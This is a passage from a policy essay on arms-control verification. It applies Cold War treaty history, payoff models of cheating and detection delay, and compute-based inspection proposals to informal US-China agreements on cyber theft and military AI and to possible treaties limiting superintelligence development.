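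The talks on intermediate-range missiles in the 1980s offer a better test because the weapons and the two rivals stayed the same while the proposed inspections changed. In the first round, the United States proposed inspections anywhere at any time, then realized it could not safely accept them itself. In the second round, it asked for access to a single missile factory, with a sensor at the exit that would identify a banned missile without revealing the design of permitted ones. The two countries signed a treaty in 1987.

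Mikhail Gorbachev had also come to power between the two rounds, so the new inspections may not fully explain the result. In a 2026 book described in New Books Network's *Enemies in Agreement*, Vaynman argues that uncertainty caused by political changes, such as a new leader, can itself make arms control possible.

Coe and Vaynman note that the arms races they studied account for almost 40 percent of the world's military spending over two centuries. This figure does not show how much of the spending on those races safer inspections would have prevented.

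### When a weapon looks like a civilian product

Inspectors have to look more closely when a weapon resembles a civilian product. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe 2023) classifies 24 military technologies by how easily an observer can tell military from civilian uses, and by how widely armed forces and industry use them. Opening a widely used technology to inspectors is riskier because they could also see the many other secrets around it.

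| | Few uses | Many uses |
|---|---|---|
| **Military use easy to recognize** | Long-range missiles since 1970: best prospects for agreement | Warships, aircraft: agreements that rely on intelligence or restricted inspections |
| **Military use hard to recognize** | Nuclear technology: agreements with intrusive inspections | Cyber weapons, drones, satellites since 1970: the "dead zone" |

States sometimes accept intrusive inspections of nuclear plants because these reveal little about their tanks or aircraft. Inspectors have to go inside because the same plant can enrich uranium for a power station or a bomb. In 1967, West German officials worried that Soviet inspectors would steal industrial secrets, but they also saw that inspections would show Moscow they were not building a bomb.

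The United States and the Soviet Union held three failed rounds of talks on banning anti-satellite weapons between 1978 and 1989. In the 1960s American intelligence could readily tell a scientific satellite from a weapon, but by the late 1970s a spacecraft that could dock with a satellite to repair it could also wreck it. The Soviets wanted the ban to cover the American Space Shuttle. The Americans insisted that the shuttle was not a weapon but struggled to prove it. In 1984 the Reagan administration told Congress that nobody could verify a comprehensive ban and that inspections could expose sensitive information.

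Biotechnology was the only one of the five technologies in the dead zone to produce an agreement, the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972. The convention has no inspection system, and the Soviet Union ran a large secret weapons program after joining it. But Vaynman and Volpe's classification involves judgment, and a single case can support more than one explanation. They attribute the success of the SALT I missile talks partly to the Soviets' moving missiles into silos, which looked nothing like civilian launch pads. Coe and Vaynman credit better spy satellites. Either change would have reduced the need for inspectors.

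Vaynman and Volpe expect artificial intelligence to fall in the dead zone as well. For such technologies they suggest limiting what states do rather than what they possess, though a victim can then respond only after the damage is done. Anti-satellite weapons offer some support for this approach. Talks on banning them failed, but the halt in testing that Congress tied to Soviet restraint in 1986 was easier to monitor, because each country could see whether the other was testing even if it could not tell what every spacecraft was for.

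### Does informality solve the problem?

Governments can choose an agreement's legal form separately from how much inspection it allows, so giving up on a treaty does not make inspections any safer. SALT I and the 1987 INF Treaty were both binding, but SALT I relied on satellites while the INF Treaty sent inspectors. Informal agreements have varied too. The nuclear test moratorium of 1958 to 1961 had no inspectors, but the nonbinding Iran nuclear deal had extensive inspections of civilian nuclear sites. The deal left out military bases where Iran had reportedly tested explosives for a bomb. Coe and Vaynman think easy access to those bases might have given the United States targets for a future attack.

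An informal agreement frees a leader from having to persuade senators that verification is adequate. This is useful if the country's own intelligence is good enough to detect cheating and the senators are asking for more verification than is needed. If the intelligence is not good enough, the leader has accepted a risk that the senators would have rejected, and cheating may go undetected.

Governments may also prefer to raise a suspected violation quietly. Coe and Vaynman cite research by Allison Carnegie and Austin Carson on how publishing evidence of cheating can make the next violation harder to catch, presumably because the cheat learns how it was found out. Formal agreements can also provide for private discussion. The SALT agreements set up a joint commission where the two governments could discuss compliance in private.

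### How delay helps a cheat

The earlier game, in which a state gets 5 for cheating a rival that holds back, 3 for mutual restraint and 1 for mutual defection, assumed that the rival noticed at once. Suppose instead that cheating goes unseen for k periods. The cheat gets 5 in each of them and 1 in every period after that. With a discount factor of δ, the two choices are worth:

- Holding back for good: 3/(1 − δ)
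- Cheating: 5(1 − δᵏ)/(1 − δ) + δᵏ/(1 − δ) = (5 − 4δᵏ)/(1 − δ)

A state does at least as well by holding back when 3 ≥ 5 − 4δᵏ, or δᵏ ≥ 0.5, where δ is the discount factor and k is the number of periods the rival takes to notice. The discount factor must be at least 0.5 if the rival notices after one period, and at least about 0.84 if it takes four.

A treaty helps little. If a state that breaks it also suffers a one-time reputation loss of 1 in the last period before its rival retaliates, the condition becomes 3δᵏ + δᵏ⁻¹ ≥ 2.

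| Periods before the rival notices | Discount factor needed: informal promise | Discount factor needed: treaty |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.33 |
| 2 | 0.71 | 0.67 |
| 4 | 0.84 | 0.83 |
| 8 | 0.92 | 0.91 |

The treaty makes a large difference when the rival notices cheating quickly, but almost none after a delay of four periods, because by then the cheat has collected four high payoffs and the loss of reputation comes late. A long deception might damage a state's reputation more than a short one, but even a reputational loss of 3 would lower the four-period threshold only to 0.81. Inspections that cut the delay from four periods to one would lower the threshold much further, to 0.50 without a treaty and 0.33 with one.

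Whether a delay in learning of cheating is too long depends on how soon the cheater benefits. A battleship was no use until it was finished, so a navy that learned of a rival's ship a year after work began still had time to respond. A state that cheated to gain a lead in a technology that improves every few months would benefit much sooner.

The delay also includes the time a government takes to act on what it knows. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), an American research group skeptical of arms control, complains that Washington is usually reluctant to call out violations because it wants to protect the negotiating process. If a government takes two periods to discover cheating and two more to decide how to respond, the other side can benefit from cheating for four periods.

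## What the United States and China have promised each other on cyber theft and AI, and in what form

The United States and China have no treaty with each other on hacking or AI, two areas where cheating is hard to detect. Since 2015 their leaders have instead reached four main informal agreements.

| Date and place | Promise | How it became public | Chinese confirmation | Means of checking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
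| September 2015, Washington | No government support for commercial cyber theft | Separate statements by both governments | Yes | Regular talks between ministers, but no inspections |
| November 2024, Lima | Human control over the use of nuclear weapons | Separate statements by both governments | Yes | None |
| September 2026, Washington | A dialogue on AI and a channel for AI incidents | Separate statements by both governments | Yes, in different words | None |
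| November 2026, Shenzhen | Human involvement in major military decisions that use AI | A television interview with the US treasury secretary | Not in Xinhua's account of the meeting | None |

### The 2015 promise on commercial hacking

Obama announced the first agreement with Xi beside him at the White House on September 25, 2015. According to the American fact sheet, "neither country's government will conduct or knowingly support cyber-enabled theft of intellectual property" to give its companies a competitive advantage.

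The promise covered commercial theft but not ordinary espionage. American officials suspected that China had recently stolen the records of more than 21 million people from the US government's personnel office, but the promise would not have prohibited that.

Xi was under pressure to agree. In 2014 the Justice Department had charged five Chinese military officers with hacking American companies, and shortly before the visit American officials told reporters they were preparing sanctions on Chinese firms. The two governments also agreed to hold ministerial meetings twice a year to review how each side handled the other's requests for help with hacking cases, and to set up a hotline for urgent problems. Neither side could inspect the other's hacking units, but American companies and security firms could look for intruders in their own networks.

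In June 2016 the security firm FireEye reported that successful intrusions by 72 groups it suspected of working in China or for Chinese interests had fallen by about 90 percent in two years. But the decline began in mid-2014, more than a year before the promise. FireEye thought that Xi's reorganization of the armed forces, public exposure of Chinese hacking and American threats had all contributed. Its figures did not separate commercial theft from other spying, and better-hidden intrusions would have looked like a decline.

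Some attempts at commercial theft seem to have continued throughout. CrowdStrike, another security firm, said that hackers it linked to the Chinese government had tried to break into seven American technology and drug companies in the three weeks after the announcement, starting the next day.

The Trump administration and China reaffirmed the 2015 commitment in October 2017. A year later Rob Joyce, a senior official at the National Security Agency, said that China was well beyond the bounds of the commitment. In December 2018 the Justice Department charged two men with stealing data from technology companies in association with China's Ministry of State Security, and Deputy Attorney General Rod Rosenstein said that the thefts violated the commitment. China's foreign ministry accused the United States of fabricating the case.

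Such a dispute is hard to settle even with good evidence of a break-in, because whether the break-in violated the promise depends on the hacker's purpose. A stolen design for a jet engine could help an air force, an airliner manufacturer or both.

### The 2024 statement on nuclear weapons

Joe Biden and Xi met in Lima on November 16, 2024, two months before Biden left office. In their accounts of the meeting, both governments said the leaders had affirmed the need to "maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". The leaders also agreed on the need to develop military AI prudently and responsibly, but did not specify what that would involve.

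The statement required nothing new of the United States, which had already committed to human control in its 2022 nuclear policy review. In May 2024 an American official publicly urged China and Russia to make a similar commitment, so China's agreement was the main gain.

Neither side can check whether the other is complying without inspecting its nuclear command systems, which would reveal too much. The statement also does not rule out using AI to analyze warnings of an attack or recommend a response, as long as a person makes the final decision. Both sides may comply anyway, because a leader who let a machine launch nuclear weapons would give up personal control over them.

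### The AI dialogue and incident channel of September 2026

American and Chinese officials met in Geneva in May 2024 to discuss AI risks but reached no agreement. Two years later, Trump and Xi agreed in Beijing to launch an intergovernmental dialogue, according to Tsinghua CISS's *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S.* On September 20, 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent met Vice Premier He Lifeng in New York for talks focused on trade and AI, according to Reuters' *Bessent says US, China had successful meeting with focus on trade, AI* (2026). China's commerce ministry described the AI discussion as the first under the two countries' trade consultations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026).

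Xi then made a state visit to Washington. The White House published the results late on September 25, and China's State Council published its own version the next day. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both. They agree on the substance, which is a dialogue on risks and benefits and a communication channel for incidents, but differ in three details:

- **Name.** The White House called the technology "Super Intelligence (SI)", the term Trump prefers. The State Council called it AI.
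- **Status.** The White House said the two countries had "established" the dialogue. The State Council said they had agreed on establishing it.
- **Date.** The White House said the next exchange would take place "by November 2026", and the State Council said "in November 2026".

The White House also said that the two sides had agreed to use Trump's term, according to *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026). If they had, Beijing disregarded that agreement within hours. These differences do little harm while the two countries are promising only to talk. But if they agreed to limit what each may build, a disagreement over what to call the technology could become one over what the limit covers.

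The incident channel, which some people have compared to the Cold War hotline, is even less defined. Berkowitz points out that it is unclear which incidents would be serious enough to justify using it. As late as November 17, public statements did not explain who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

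According to *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, a commentary by Yuyuan Tantian, an account linked to Chinese state television, a person involved in the talks on the Chinese side blamed a lack of time and said the two countries planned to take up specific issues in November. The commentary argued that the channel must not remain an oral arrangement, and that the two countries should settle which incidents they must report, how quickly, what information they must share, and what to do if one fails to report.

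It is unclear whether the November exchange took place. In a speech on November 10, Bessent said that Trump and Xi's meeting in Shenzhen the following week would advance the dialogue. He expected the two countries to share good practice on testing advanced models before release, according to ChinaTechNews' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Five days after that meeting, a caption in Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), an opinion article by Gilad Abiri, still described the exchange as scheduled for November. By early December, there was no public sign of a separate session. The governments may count the leaders' conversation as the exchange, since neither announcement specified who had to attend.

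### The Shenzhen understanding of November 2026

Trump and Xi met on November 19 during a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders. The next day Bessent, who had been on the trip, told CNBC that the two leaders had reached an understanding on military AI. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters report, quotes the interview at length.

Bessent described the commitment in three ways. He said that humans should be involved in "any military decisions that SI makes", that AI should not be autonomous in "major military actions", and that no major military operation should begin without a human involved. The first version would cover a drone choosing a single target, while the third might be satisfied if a general ordered an offensive and left every later decision to machines. Bessent did not define "major" or "involved", and there is no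 published joint text.

China has not clearly confirmed any of these versions, nor is it known to have denied them. In *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), the state news agency Xinhua reports that Xi called on the two countries to guard against AI's safety risks and keep it under human control. That is compatible with what Bessent described, but it is Xi's own proposal and does not mention military decisions. According to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026), the Chinese foreign ministry's account also records Trump calling for cooperation on "super intelligence" but describes no specific safety mechanism.

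At the same summit, Trump said that the United States opposed global regulation that could control or stifle AI, but accepted that AI's harmful elements needed careful management. Xi had called in July for shared rules and technical standards. Bessent said that the military understanding was separate from competition over AI, and that American laboratories must keep their lead. Three days before the leaders met, the Commerce Department had further restricted China's access to advanced AI chips. The understanding therefore concerns how armed forces use AI and does not slow AI development.

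Trump and Xi are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December. As of December 5, neither government appeared to have published an agreed text of the Shenzhen understanding.

### Which explanations fit the record

The need for Senate consent may explain why the two countries have no treaty, but it does not explain why the Shenzhen understanding is so informal. Trump and Xi could have signed a detailed nonbinding text without asking the Senate, and Xi faced no veto at home. Leaving the promise oral probably kept it outside the law on reporting nonbinding agreements to Congress, but there is no evidence that this influenced Trump.

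The September summit allows a rough comparison between AI and other subjects. *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (Wu, 2026) reports that the two governments agreed to sign a memorandum on preventing military crises. The White House said that China would import at least 10 million metric tons of American coal in 2027 and 2028. On AI, the two governments produced only a few general sentences. The leaders and their domestic institutions were the same for all three subjects, so the veto explanation cannot account for the difference.

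The design view can explain this difference, because governments know how to measure coal but have not agreed on what counts as an AI incident. The design view also fits the plan to begin with general terms and settle the details later. The comparison is imperfect because the two armed forces had already signed memoranda in 2014 on avoiding dangerous encounters, so their negotiators had something to build on.

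The power view fits the two leaders' positions in 2026. Trump was reluctant to add guardrails in September because he wanted to preserve American leadership in AI. Xi asked for shared rules, and Bessent considers China's chip industry many years behind. The view fits the 2015 agreement less well. That agreement mainly restrained China, so on this view Washington should have wanted a treaty. Perhaps Washington thought a treaty was not worth the effort, or knew that China would refuse one.

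On the reputation view, China risked more of its reputation in 2015, when it made a specific commitment in its own public statement, than it did in Shenzhen. If the United States accused China of letting machines make military decisions, China could answer that it had never made the promise Bessent described. Russia used a similar defense over the Presidential Nuclear Initiatives.

The alleged breach of the 2015 promise did not stop American presidents from making new agreements with Xi. Downs and Jones would expect this if hacking reveals little about how a government will handle nuclear weapons or military AI. The later promises may also have required so little that Washington hardly needed to trust Beijing.

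Tacit restraint explains the 2015 cyber theft case best. American companies could see some of the hacking, and the threat of sanctions gave China a reason to hold back even without a promise. This explanation works poorly for military AI, because a state can hardly make its restraint depend on its rival's if it cannot tell whether an officer or a machine chose the rival's target.

All four agreements are informal, so we cannot tell from them whether a treaty would have changed either country's conduct. It is also not publicly known whether either government privately proposed a more formal agreement that the other refused. The brief public statements could have resulted from an American wish to keep a lead, Chinese reluctance to accept outside checks, or shared uncertainty about the technology.

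## Why rival AI powers might prefer unwritten forbearance to a treaty, and what it would cost them

None of the four informal agreements between the United States and China limits how capable an AI system either country may build. Suppose both governments feared a rushed bid for superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at nearly all intellectual tasks. Each might worry that its rival would use superintelligence to dominate it, or that whoever built the system would lose control of it. The two leaders could negotiate a treaty, or they could rely on unwritten forbearance, with each government keeping its country's laboratories from making such a bid as long as the other seemed to be doing the same.

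### The case for leaving it unwritten

Speed is a better argument for informality with AI than it was with most Cold War weapons. According to Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, the best score on an index that combines many tests of AI began to rise almost twice as fast in about April 2024. New START, one of the quicker arms treaties, took nearly two years from the first talks to entry into force. An AI treaty that took as long would apply to systems its drafters had never seen, whereas a government can change its own unwritten limit in a day.

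Negotiators would also have to decide what to limit, and AI developers disagree about that. The obvious candidate is training compute, the amount of calculation used to train a model, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). On December 4, 2026, Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed that most of the Claude models the company released in 2026 took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train, including some that set new records. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports that Kaplan credits rapid progress in algorithms and considers compute an insufficient guide to what a model can do.

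Anthropic had called 10²⁶ FLOP a starting point for regulation, but since June it has recommended a threshold of 10²⁵ because the higher one could miss some strong models, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). Even a well-chosen threshold would go out of date. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) estimates that algorithms become about six times as efficient each year, so a year later developers can reach the same level with about a sixth of the compute.

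Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, had proposed a different measure in November: pretraining loss, which shows how badly a model predicts text after the first stage of its training. Under his proposal, laboratories would adopt common limits based partly on loss, and would not cross each limit until they could understand and monitor their models well enough. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, replied that loss is an excellent research tool but has drawbacks as a basis for limits. One is that it does not reflect reinforcement learning, the later stage that teaches a model to solve problems and write code.

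That stage can make a large difference to a model's capabilities. Three successive versions of Claude Sonnet had nearly the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's internal index of capabilities. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than its o3 model but scored 137 to o3's 149. A limit on loss alone might push developers into more reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks could bring safety risks of its own.

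This disagreement is a good reason not to write one number into a treaty, but it also makes unwritten forbearance harder. Schelling's tacit limits worked best when they were simple and obvious, and two governments that cannot define a limit in a text are unlikely to find it easier to infer one from each other's conduct. Each could decide on its own to allow no model larger than the largest that already exists, but laboratories usually keep the sizes of their models secret. They could also limit a kind of development rather than its size, such as AI systems improving themselves without human oversight, which Kaplan wants to prevent. But nobody outside a laboratory can see whether people are overseeing the work.

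The risk of inspection is a stronger reason to leave forbearance unwritten. A trained model consists of numbers called weights, and anyone who copies them has the model. An inspector with enough access to check what a data center is computing might be able to steal the weights, or learn what the armed forces use the model for. Coe and Vaynman found the same problem in arms control generally.

Even a friendly inspection can expose sensitive information. In October 2026 Anthropic gave METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, unusually wide access to study how much AI was speeding up the company's research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to remove information that could help other developers. The US government would hardly want to show the same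 evidence to Chinese inspectors.

Finally, neither leader would have to admit to holding back. Worries about catastrophic risks had put AI at the top of the agenda for Trump and Xi's September meeting, according to the Atlantic Council's *Don't count on Trump and Xi to slow down AI* (2026). Yet Trump has publicly opposed global AI regulation. A president who has done that might privately accept a limit that would be humiliating to announce, much as Kennedy did when he agreed to remove the missiles from Turkey. Xi might be reluctant to tell the Chinese public that China had agreed to stop while it was behind.

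### Restraint through the threat of sabotage

Rival governments don't need promises from each other if each can sabotage the other's bid for AI dominance. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) calls this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after nuclear mutual assured destruction. A state would begin by spying on a rival's project. If it saw a bid for dominance, it could have insiders tamper with the training data, or have hackers covertly degrade the training so that the finished model performed poorly. It could then move to open cyberattacks on the data center's power or cooling and, as a last resort, bomb the building.

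Hendrycks and colleagues argue that a state which expects all this will not make the bid, so the standoff can hold "without lengthy treaty negotiations". They doubt that a state could protect its project by building it underground. Construction could take three to five times as long as for an ordinary data center, the total cost would be several hundred billion dollars, and the project would still be vulnerable to hackers and disloyal employees.

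Sabotage has an advantage over ordinary retaliation because it can stop a cheating state before that state benefits. But a state must first recognize that its rival is cheating. A data center that is training a dangerous model can look much like one that is answering customers' questions, and attacking the wrong one would be a disaster. Training also sometimes fails by accident. Hendrycks and colleagues point out that this gives saboteurs cover, but it could also lead a government to blame its rival for an accidental failure and retaliate.

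They therefore recommend that each state make clear which actions would provoke which response, and use the threat of sabotage to demand inspections. They even favor formal understandings, comparable to the ABM Treaty, against fortifying data centers, so sabotage on these terms is more a way of obtaining agreements than a replacement for them. They do not expect the standoff to last for decades.

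Unwritten forbearance may also stop working. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) warns that better surveillance and security, partly produced by AI, could make covert sabotage infeasible. Deterrence would then depend on the threat of missile attacks. A nuclear power might not believe such a threat from another nuclear power, and if it did, the next crisis over a data center could become a war.

### What a treaty would contain

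The most detailed proposal comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that considers superintelligence likely to cause human extinction if anyone builds it with present methods. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, propose a halt that could last for decades. The United States and China would lead the agreement through an executive council and try to bring in every other country. Its main terms are:

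- **Training.** No one could train a model with more than 10²⁴ FLOP. Training between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP would need approval and monitoring, and smaller projects would need neither.
- **Chips.** No one could keep more than the equivalent of 16 H100s, a common Nvidia AI chip, outside monitored sites. In 2025 that many cost about $500,000.
- **Research.** Governments would ban research that advanced toward superintelligence or made the agreement harder to verify.
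- **Enforcement.** The parties could use export controls, sanctions and visa bans, and disrupt a project if necessary.

The training limit is severe. The Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, four times the maximum. But better algorithms could make the limit ineffective fairly quickly. If they became six times as efficient every year, then in about two and a half years a model trained at the limit would match one trained with 10²⁶ FLOP today. The research ban is meant to prevent this, so it matters at least as much as the limit. The parties could also lower the limit later, and Scher and colleagues want few governments to have a say in such changes so that they can happen quickly.

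The proposal would especially disadvantage the United States, which would give up its lead in AI. Scher and colleagues also accept that the world would lose some benefits of AI, that verification might leak secrets, and that the agreement could create openings for authoritarian rule. In 2025 they thought the proposal would be technically sufficient if governments carried it out at once, but that governments lacked the political will.

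Finke starts from a similar limit on compute and asks how it should end. The agreement would last five years, during which a new organization would work out the conditions for safely raising the limit. These would cover AI systems that escape control, catastrophic misuse and severe social disruption. If the parties could not agree on the conditions, they could extend the agreement for two years or let it lapse. This responds to the complaint that nobody yet knows what to measure, since the parties would adopt a crude limit first and then design a better one.

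A party could leave sooner because of extraordinary events, but would have to give four months' notice. Finke chose that period because the fastest construction of a frontier data center so far took about four months. If a country outside the agreement began building one, a party could withdraw before the outsider finished. With a much longer notice period, the party would still be bound while the outsider caught up.

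Four months' notice would protect China less well against an American withdrawal. Finke puts Chinese models about seven months behind American ones, so China would have little chance of catching up before the limits lapsed. But it would still get a warning, which an unwritten understanding would not guarantee.

Either treaty would give the parties a standard for checking each other's conduct, which Yeltsin's pledges of partial cuts lacked. A treaty could require each country to declare its chips at the start, and could define which training counts toward the limit. It could also make the commitment public enough to survive a change of leader. A five-year agreement signed in early 2027 would run well past the end of Trump's term in January 2029, though the next president could give notice of withdrawal.

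### What inspectors could check, and how soon

Hendrycks and colleagues think a treaty that nobody could verify would be "toothless". Two technical studies reach more hopeful conclusions about verification, but both find that the least intrusive methods are also the least ready. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) examines how the United States and China could check compliance with a limit on training if both governments were well funded and trying to cheat. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) covers projects that use thousands of advanced chips for several months.

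| Method | How soon | Access it requires | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| National intelligence | Now | No permission from the other side | The finding may be hard to prove to others |
| Inspectors who count chips and install cameras | Now | Entry to data centers | Counting chips does not show what they compute |
| Interviews and programs for whistleblowers | Almost ready | Contact with employees | Loyal employees may lie or keep quiet |
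| Secure devices attached to existing chips | Under two years to design and test one version | Equipment beside the chips | Governments may tamper with the devices |
| Network taps and power sensors | After more research | Equipment inside data centers | A cheat may be able to disguise its work |
| Security features inside chips | After more research | Control over chip design, and perhaps new chips | Neither side may trust the manufacturer |

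Scher and Thiergart conclude that most of the methods they studied need years of research. Physical access can often substitute for missing technology, so governments could start soon if they were willing to let inspectors in. Baker and colleagues think that each of six separate layers of checks could eventually provide meaningful evidence, but that a determined government could probably get around the chip-based ones for now.

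The basic method for checking a training limit resembles an audit. Each data center keeps a record of what its chips do. Inspectors rerun part of the declared work on computers that both sides trust, then check whether enough unexplained chip time remains for a forbidden project. Suppose a site with 10,000 chips has 7.2 million chip-hours available in a 30-day month, and inspectors can account for 7 million. The remaining 200,000 chip-hours would be too few for a project that needs a million.

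However, five such sites would together have a million unexplained chip-hours, and developers are getting better at spreading one training project across several places. Scher and Thiergart therefore think inspectors might have to monitor fairly small data centers. They prefer tracking chips from the factory to searching for secret buildings, because only a few companies can make the most advanced chips.

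A research ban would be hard to verify. A new algorithm can begin as a few pages of notes, so governments would have to question scientists and protect informants rather than count equipment. They could probably verify a limit on very large training projects soon with intrusive inspections, and with less intrusive ones after several years of work. But they have no comparably good way to check whether a small team is making training more efficient.

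Better technology could ease the conflict between checking and secrecy. The devices in these studies would ideally report whether a site had complied without revealing its models or data. If they worked, inspections could more often be good enough to deter cheating without being too dangerous to allow. Both governments could pay for the research now without agreeing on any limit.

### When the prize is decisive

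In the earlier game, a treaty's legal form would add almost nothing if the gain from cheating were large enough. Suppose each state still gets 3 when both hold back and 1 when both cheat, but a state that builds superintelligence while its rival waits gets 50 instead of 5. An informal promise then holds only if the discount factor is at least (50 − 3)/(50 − 1), or about 0.959. A treaty that adds a reputational penalty of 1 for cheating lowers this threshold to (49 − 3)/(49 − 1), or about 0.958. When cheating yielded 5, the same penalty lowered the threshold from 1/2 to 1/3.

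Now suppose the rival has a chance s of stopping the attempt in time. If it succeeds, the cheat gets only 1 in that period, so the expected payoff from cheating falls to 50 − 49s. Mutual restraint still ends after any attempt, and a state that breaks a treaty still loses reputation.

| Situation | Discount factor needed: informal promise | Discount factor needed: treaty |
|---|---|---|
| The rival takes four periods to notice | 0.990 | 0.990 |
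| The rival notices after one period | 0.959 | 0.958 |
| The rival has a 50 percent chance of stopping the attempt | 0.918 | 0.915 |
| The rival has a 90 percent chance of stopping the attempt | 0.592 | 0.487 |

When the stakes are this high, detection and the power to respond therefore matter far more than whether the agreement is a treaty. In the last row, however, a rival can usually stop an attempt, so cheating is still tempting enough to worry about but no longer overwhelmingly so. The damage to reputation from breaking a treaty then helps deter cheating again, so a treaty and the ability to respond work better together than either does alone.

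This calculation is a problem for Finke's version of the agreement. Finke assumes, as a pessimistic case, that no party can shut down another's AI projects and that a great power would comply mainly to protect its reputation. If superintelligence is as valuable as both sides fear, concern for reputation will not be enough to make them comply.

Even the figure of 0.959 may be too hopeful, because the game assumes that the losing state can still retaliate. If the winner gained permanent dominance, it would keep getting its 50 in later periods, and no discount factor would make holding back the better choice. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) contrasts this with a nuclear standoff, where a first strike is worthwhile only if the value of winning exceeds:

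(I + (1 − π)D)/π

Here π is the chance of destroying the rival's weapons before it can use them, D is the damage from retaliation, and I is a fixed loss from acting. With I at 1 and D at 100, winning would have to be worth 910 to justify a strike with a 10 percent chance of success, but only about 12 to justify one with a 90 percent chance. The first number is so large because the rival could retaliate with its surviving weapons. In the paper's model of an AI race, however, the winner dominates in every field and the loser has no second strike.

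Superintelligence might not give a state absolute dominance. The system might fail to find every submarine or disable every missile, and a loser with nuclear weapons would not be helpless. But a government that thinks dominance is even fairly likely has to detect and stop a rival's bid for it before it succeeds, because punishment afterward, including the loss of future treaties, might come too late.

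The danger of losing control of AI reduces the incentive to cheat. Scher and colleagues report that many experts put the chance of AI causing human extinction at around 10 percent. If a rushed bid has a 10 percent chance of ending in a catastrophe worth −L to the state that makes it, the expected payoff is 0.9 × 50 − 0.1 × L. This equals 3, the payoff from holding back, when L is 420. A leader who thinks L is greater than 420 has no reason to cheat.

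If both leaders thought this way, they might need neither a treaty nor a threat. But neither can see the other's true preferences, which is the difficulty Verdier identified. Hendrycks and colleagues also worry that officials might accept a risk of more than 10 percent if they thought they would otherwise fall behind. A rival can learn little about this from a private assurance. It would learn more if data centers were opened to inspectors, because a government planning a secret bid would have much more to lose by letting them in.

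### Private laboratories and third countries

Private companies build most frontier AI in the United States, so a president who promises Xi that American laboratories will hold back may lack the legal power to stop them. This problem does not arise with missiles, which belong to governments. Obama already had the powers he needed for the Iran deal. But if existing law did not let a president block a training project, the president would have to ask Congress for a new statute, which would make the restraint public.

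A treaty might not supply that power by itself either. Scher and colleagues expect governments to enforce the research ban through domestic law, which in the United States would probably require Congress to pass legislation in addition to the Senate approving the treaty. But the treaty would at least give lawmakers a public reason to pass that legislation.

Companies can also hold back voluntarily. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, announced on November 30, 2026, that the company had delayed pretraining its next model until January to improve security and safety. Such restraint may be useful, but Beijing could not treat it as a commitment by Washington, and a company can abandon it when a competitor gets ahead.

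It is also hard to tell from outside how fast a laboratory is improving its software, which badly weakens tacit restraint. METR had wide access at Anthropic, yet much of the evidence it saw had several plausible interpretations. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) add in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the capabilities most relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure. A foreign intelligence agency would usually know less than METR did.

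Some researchers think governments could limit the computing power that laboratories use for research, instead of the size of any one model. New ideas are of little use to a laboratory without the computing power to test them. *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (Tadepalli, 2026) models software progress as proportional to labor^0.55 × compute^0.45, where compute is the computing power available for experiments.

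*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) gives an example in which a company cuts the share of its computing power used to improve capabilities from 66 to 20 percent. In Tadepalli's model, this would slow software progress by about 42 percent if research labor stayed the same. If AI systems doubled that labor, progress would be only about 15 percent slower. A fixed limit on research compute would therefore help, but governments would have to tighten it as AI took over more of the work.

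Auditors would also need to know which work to count. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define "capabilities activities" for the purpose of pacing?*, would rather count some harmless research than let a company relabel work that speeds up AI. Dean and Larsen think their basic auditing method would not withstand determined cheating, but that extra measures could keep the error to about 6 percent. Two governments would find it very hard to work out such rules by watching each other's conduct.

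In *backslashN's Shortform*, on the forum LessWrong, backslashN (2026) called Anthropic's recent disclosure about training compute "really bad news" for international agreements that rely on checking compute. Another user, Vladimir Nesov, replied that the disclosure covered most Claude models but not necessarily the strongest, and that what matters is how much compute the dangerous capabilities need. Nesov is right that a limit can still work if it is low enough. But the lower the limit, the more data centers inspectors must visit and the easier it is to hide a violation.

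Third countries would eventually undermine any bargain between only two. Scher and colleagues estimate that the United States would gain about six months by pausing alone, before a Chinese company caught up. If China paused too, the next country would probably catch up in a couple of years. A treaty would not bind countries outside it, but it would create an organization they could join and a public basis for sanctions and chip controls. If the two governments kept their restraint secret, they could not easily ask other countries to show the same restraint.

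### Starting without a text

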